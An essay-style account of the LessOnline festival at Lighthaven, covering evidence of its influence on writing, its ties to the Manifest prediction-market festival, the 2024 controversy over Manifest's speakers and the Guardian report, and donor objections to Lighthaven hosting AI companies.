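The best-documented example of an idea passing through the festival is in a donor's comment on Lightcone Infrastructure's December 2025 post. The idea began in one of Lighthaven's alcoves, and the donor developed it with friends in one of the halls. After some peer pressure, they talked about it on a podcast. They wrote it up as their first LessWrong post, then expanded it into talks at LessOnline, Manifest and an effective altruism conference in New York.

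This fits well with Lightcone's theory of how a reader becomes a contributor. But LessOnline comes late in the story, as a place to present an idea that already existed in writing. The donor had also spent two weeks at Lighthaven that year and gone to many other meetups, so it is hard to say what the festival added. They said their involvement had left them tired and behind on everything, and had hurt their personal life. They wrote that they could not keep a straight face while thanking Lightcone for making them more productive. They gave about $5,000 anyway, because they thought the community was on to something.

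Another commenter described a research paper that had done a lot for their career. They had met their co-author while visiting Lighthaven during a MATS programme, and another researcher there argued that they should drop their plan for a new architecture and work on an evaluation instead. That in-person conversation changed the direction of the research, which is the kind of effect Lightcone hopes for. But the commenter was unsure whether the paper needed Lighthaven, since another shared office had also helped and might have been enough. This also happened during a programme lasting months rather than a festival weekend. The closest example from LessOnline itself is from Aaronson, who said he used it partly for research meetings with colleagues in AI alignment but did not say what came of them.

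All these people were writing in public about something they liked, and two of them were commenting on a request for donations. But a former donor in the same comments, who had given $100,000 the year before, had decided not to give again, partly because they were unenthusiastic about most conferences. They agreed that Lightcone multiplies other people's efforts to an extraordinary degree, but said there were few people whose efforts they wanted multiplied. By that reasoning, even good evidence that the festival led to particular work would not settle much, because the work might not have been worth doing.

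No one seems to have counted what LessOnline attendees wrote afterwards. Lightcone did count this for Inkhaven, whose residents wrote 28% of the posts on LessWrong in November 2025 and received about 42% of the karma. The month cost Lightcone around $50,000 net, mainly because it could not rent the campus to anyone else. Residents brought in $2,000 to $4,000 each, though about half needed financial help, and sponsors added about $75,000.

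The karma figures can't show how a stay at Lighthaven affects someone's writing if the residents were already better writers than average, and Lightcone itself described them as great writers. One could compare the residents' posts with their own earlier ones and with posts by people who applied but could not come.

The posts were probably selected too. Forty-one people publishing every day for 30 days would produce about 1,230 posts, and only 212, about one in six, were on LessWrong. Most of the rest presumably went on the residents' own blogs. If they saved their better or more suitable pieces for the forum, the average of 50 karma reflects selected work rather than a typical day's writing. This weakens Habryka's argument that the residents did well despite the daily deadline.

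It is also unclear how much of this writing would have appeared elsewhere online anyway. One critic quoted by Lightcone Infrastructure argued that more posts on LessWrong are of little benefit if they come at the expense of independent blogs, which the critic thought were better for discussion because they encourage less groupthink. The residents published more in November than almost anyone does in a month, so some of the writing must have been extra, but a count of posts on one website can't show how much.

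## The link with Manifest and criticism of the hosts

LessOnline began as an addition to Manifest, a festival about prediction markets, in which people bet on whether something will happen and the price serves as a rough probability. Manifold, a company that runs an online prediction market, organised the first Manifest at Lighthaven in September 2023. According to Manifest (2024), 250 people came. By Arnold's account, Manifold then approached Lightcone about holding a second one, with a summer camp before or after it. Lightcone decided to hold its own related festival the weekend before, so that the camp would fill the days in between.

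### One season, two sets of organisers

The three events have kept that order. In 2026, Summer Camp ran from 8 to 11 June and Manifest from 12 to 14 June. Visitors can attend any combination, but a joint ticket is cheaper. The discount was $200 in 2024, according to Manifold (2024), and $350 in 2026, according to Manifest (2026).

Manifold hoped that ten days of repeated meetings would lead to more lasting friendships and collaborations than two or three days could. The longer format is also a better fit than a single weekend for Habryka's view that people become contributors slowly. Neither organiser seems to have published a comparison of people who stayed the whole season with people who came for one festival.

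Summer Camp is the least organised of the three. People work side by side during the day, share meals, and go to informal talks or workshops in the evening. A few activities run over several days and may cost extra, such as a course in quantitative trading. About a month after announcing the first LessOnline, Pace reported about 100 tickets sold for the camp alone and expected 20 to 30 people to live on the campus that week. When a visitor from Australia was trying to save annual leave, he told them they could work for two or three days of the camp and still have plenty to do.

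Lightcone runs LessOnline, while Manifold ran Manifest 2024 together with Manifund, a nonprofit that makes grants. Manifest's core team was Austin Chen, Rachel Weinberg and Saul Munn. Lightcone and the Manifest team collaborated on Summer Camp, and an outsider could easily miss that the two events had separate organizers. In 2024, Manifest's website advertised LessOnline tickets and directed parents to LessOnline's website for childcare, and LessOnline's schedule is at a Manifest web address. Munn hosted a round of speed-friending at LessOnline, and Chen hosted the trip to Mass.

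### How the festivals differ

Manifest's 2026 announcement described the event as "ostensibly about prediction markets, but secretly about connecting with old friends". Its 2025 talks covered internal drama at the prediction market company Kalshi, life as a professional gambler, reversible cryopreservation, and how to be hot. LessOnline's 2024 schedule was just as varied, but much more of it was about writing, and only two of its 154 entry titles mention forecasting or Manifold.

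Manifest also has more betting and more business. The side events at the first Manifest included a poker tournament and wrestling in the park, both with live betting, according to *Come to Manifest 2024 (June 7-9 in Berkeley)* (2024). The 2025 festival had a startup pitch competition and a career fair where sponsors could recruit. LessOnline's 2024 schedule had nothing like the career fair.

LessOnline and Manifest share many guests. Pace's announcement of the first LessOnline named 24 writers, and ten of them were also among the 57 speakers on Manifest's website that year, including Yudkowsky, Alexander, Callard and McKenzie. Alexander's 2025 talk on AI and the Book of Revelation also appears in Manifest's *Schedule*. Manifest also draws people from finance, politics and the prediction market companies, and it hosted the guests who caused most of the controversy.

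### The dispute over Manifest's speakers

The *Special Guests* list for the first Manifest festival included several people whom critics later objected to, among them the political writer Richard Hanania, the academic Jonathan Anomaly, and Simone and Malcolm Collins, who want people to have more children.

When Manifold announced the 2024 festival on the Effective Altruism Forum, two commenters objected to the Collinses. One listed titles from their YouTube channel and doubted that the organisers could find such work intellectually honest. Munn replied that the Collinses' panel had been one of the highest rated in 2023, but he had looked at their work for only a minute or two and was relying on Chen and Weinberg to judge it.

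On 16 June 2024, a week after Manifest ended, the Guardian published a report by Jason Wilson and Ali Winston headlined "Sam Bankman-Fried funded a group with racist ties". Bankman-Fried founded FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. Quillette's *In Defence of Manifest 2024* (2024), written by an attendee, summarises the report's two main allegations: that Lightcone had used FTX money to buy Lighthaven, and that conferences there had given a platform to racists, misogynists and eugenicists.

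The report contained several errors, such as calling Manifund a prediction market and misidentifying the organisation behind the company that owns the campus. Habryka denied that any FTX money had gone into the purchase and said he had never received the reporters' request for comment. In *Against the Guardian's hit piece on Manifest*, Bentham's Bulldog (2024) accused the newspaper of collecting members' worst-sounding remarks and treating them as enough to discredit the group.

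Commenters on *Linkpost* (2024), a forum thread about the report, were more divided. One pointed out that the FTX bankruptcy estate had made the allegation about the purchase in a court complaint, which a newspaper may fairly report. Another answered that the headline stated the funding as fact, and that even the corrected article didn't mention Habryka's denial until its tenth paragraph. Others were frustrated that people were discussing the mistakes and ignoring the speakers. Their complaint was reasonable, because an error about who owns a building doesn't affect whether Manifest should have invited someone.

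The most detailed criticism from an attendee was *My experience at the controversial Manifest 2024* (2024). Its pseudonymous writer had attended all three events, mostly had a great time, and would probably go again, but thought the controversial guests had attracted people interested in "human biodiversity", a label for claims that racial groups differ genetically in traits such as intelligence. The writer called this scientific racism and described people cautiously testing whether strangers shared the interest, but gave few specific examples for fear of being identified.

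A Manifest volunteer replied that they had seen much of the same behaviour and would have stayed away if they had known. One of the organisers said he had seen nothing close to unacceptable, but acknowledged that two people had used the feedback form to report interactions he considered unacceptable. So the behaviour seems to have been real, though nobody knows how common it was.

### The arguments for and against inviting them

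Austin Chen, who had invited about 40 of the roughly 60 special guests, gave the main defence. In *Why so many “racists” at Manifest?* (Austin, 2024), he wrote that he cared more about whether a speaker had something to add than whether they had "no skeletons in their closet". Hanania had run a forecasting competition with Manifold and had written to a US regulator in support of Kalshi. Anomaly had impressed Chen with a talk on genetic screening of embryos. Chen also argued that a prediction market needs people who disagree enough to bet against each other, and that meeting in person reminds them that their opponents are human.

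Some of the disagreement was about the meaning of "eugenics". Quillette complained that the Guardian had called Anomaly a eugenicist without engaging with his arguments. Anomaly has written a paper defending eugenics, a word that would make many readers think of forced sterilisation. According to Quillette, he means voluntary choices, such as screening embryos or choosing a partner for traits one would like one's children to have.

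People disagreed more about Hanania. The Guardian described him as a right-wing writer who had published white-nationalist commentary under a pseudonym in the early 2010s. Quillette replied that he had apologised for it and had since moved towards mainstream liberalism. Peter Wildeford, a professional forecaster who runs an AI think tank, cited a more recent social media post that he read as calling black people animals. Another commenter contacted Hanania, who said he had meant criminals and people who make excuses for them, and that he had written it while emotional. Jeff Kaufman, also commenting under Austin's post, suspected that Hanania had been ambiguous on purpose so that he could fall back on the acceptable reading when challenged. Nathan Young first called Hanania's post very racist, then became less confident after hearing from people who had read it differently.

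Wildeford said he would normally be enthusiastic about Manifest but stayed away because of guests like Hanania. He wanted to talk about forecasting rather than balance someone out. The pseudonymous blogger TracingWoodgrains replied that Hanania belonged there because he defends prediction markets and tells a right-leaning audience things it doesn't want to hear, for example about factory farming. TracingWoodgrains preferred that Wildeford stay home if he would come only without Hanania.

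Isa, a black attendee, almost didn't come because of Hanania. At the festival she overheard someone asking him why black people do badly in so many areas of life, which made her uncomfortable. But she said many of the "edgy" people were very nice to her and did not spoil the event. She preferred a culture where she could argue about such things, but thought many reasonable people would not have felt fine afterwards. She asked others not to mistake that discomfort for a lack of curiosity or rigour.

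Free inquiry justifies some invitations better than others. Austin invited Brian Chau, who wants AI development to go faster, to debate Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, so the audience heard the disputed view and an informed reply. Hanania was there because he supports prediction markets. The organisers did not set out to examine his views on race, but Isa came across them anyway. His attendance may still have done some good. Young recalled Austin saying that Hanania had softened slightly on transgender people after meeting some at the first Manifest, but this is second-hand.

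Neither side in the argument about who stays away has the numbers to settle it. Critics can point to Wildeford and the volunteer, and defenders can reply that dropping speakers would drive other people away. Manifest planned for 500 to 650 people in 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024, so it doesn't seem to have shrunk much. It's impossible to tell from the total whether the people who left were the ones a forecasting festival most needs, though losing a professional forecaster is a bad sign.

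A couple of months before the 2024 festival, the organisers worried that they had invited too many controversial people and that reasonable ones would stop attending. Austin tried to compensate by inviting guests who were "warm, kind and gracious", and later thought he could have gone further. The organisers also seem to have vetted guests loosely. Munn relied on his colleagues' view of the Collinses. A co-founder of Manifold had invited two other contested guests, Steve Hsu and Razib Khan, whose work Austin knew less well.

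### How much of this applies to LessOnline

Lightcone did not choose Manifest's speakers. In a reply to *My experience at the controversial Manifest 2024*, someone on Lightcone's side said that Manifest's organisers had repeatedly stressed, when agreeing the contract, how bad it would be for them if Lightcone limited who could attend. Objections to particular invitations therefore mainly concern Manifest.

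The guest lists partly support the distinction. Austin individually defended seven guests: Hanania, the two Collinses, Anomaly, Chau, Hsu and Khan. None of them is among the 24 writers in Pace's announcement or the session hosts on LessOnline's 2024 schedule. But the announcement covers less than a quarter of the more than 100 writers Lightcone invited that year. The pseudonymous critic counted eight guests connected with eugenics or human biodiversity across both festivals, but didn't name them all or say how many were at each. Another commenter on the same post reported starting conversations about human biodiversity at LessOnline.

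Both festivals also sell tickets to anyone. Habryka wrote in the *Linkpost* thread that he had long hesitated to do this, partly because it meant losing control over who comes, though he thought it had gone surprisingly well at LessOnline. As long as the organisers sell a joint ticket, some people will attend both events. Habryka said he would not call Manifest a rationalist conference. Someone who had only read about the events online replied that if a curious friend asked whether it was one, "yes" would still be less misleading than "no", given how closely the organisers had promoted the two together. Habryka accepted that this was fair.

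A gathering can also become insular without inviting anyone controversial. nomagicpill was confident that people would love LessOnline, but only if they were already in what nomagicpill called "The Scene" of rationalist and related blogs. One of the 2024 attendees quoted in *LessOnline 2025 early bird tickets on sale* (2025) had expected to feel out of place because they didn't post much on LessWrong. They came mainly because they lived nearby. They had a great time and advised Lightcone to broaden its messaging. If the publicity put off someone who fit in well, it probably also put off others who lived too far away to take the chance.

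### Lighthaven's other customers

Some donors object to Lightcone's choice of customers for a different reason. In *Reasons against donating to Lightcone Infrastructure*, Samin (2025) complained that Lighthaven had hosted an event where Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke. Samin added that Habryka was willing to let AI companies recruit there for work on making AI more capable, perhaps charging them more "as a tax". Friends of Samin's who had donated to keep the campus open regretted it when they heard this, because they thought they were paying for a place that helps humanity survive. Samin would not donate to a good hotel that served both sides.

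Most of the post is about a private disagreement with Habryka, and LessWrong users voted it down to −60. Habryka called many of its claims false but confirmed the one about recruiting. He said the important part was the tax, which might be three or four times the normal price or more, possibly enough to cover a large part of Lightcone's operating costs for many months. He argued that at a high enough price, the event would almost certainly cost the company more than it gained.

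AI companies seem to have little reason to agree to that. They can afford other venues, and one that accepted the price would presumably expect to gain more than it paid. A better argument for Habryka would be that Lightcone could do more good with the money than the company could do harm with a weekend's recruiting, though a donor could accept this and still want to know the price.

He had already described the general policy in June 2024, when he wrote that Lighthaven would rent to almost anyone who paid enough. He said there was a substantial chance it would host retreats for teams working on AI capabilities, though he condemned the actions of "basically no group of people" more. LessOnline depends on the same campus, and its first programme included sessions by researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. Donors who want Lightcone to have nothing to do with AI companies would have reason to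 object to the festival too, even though both researchers were known for safety work.
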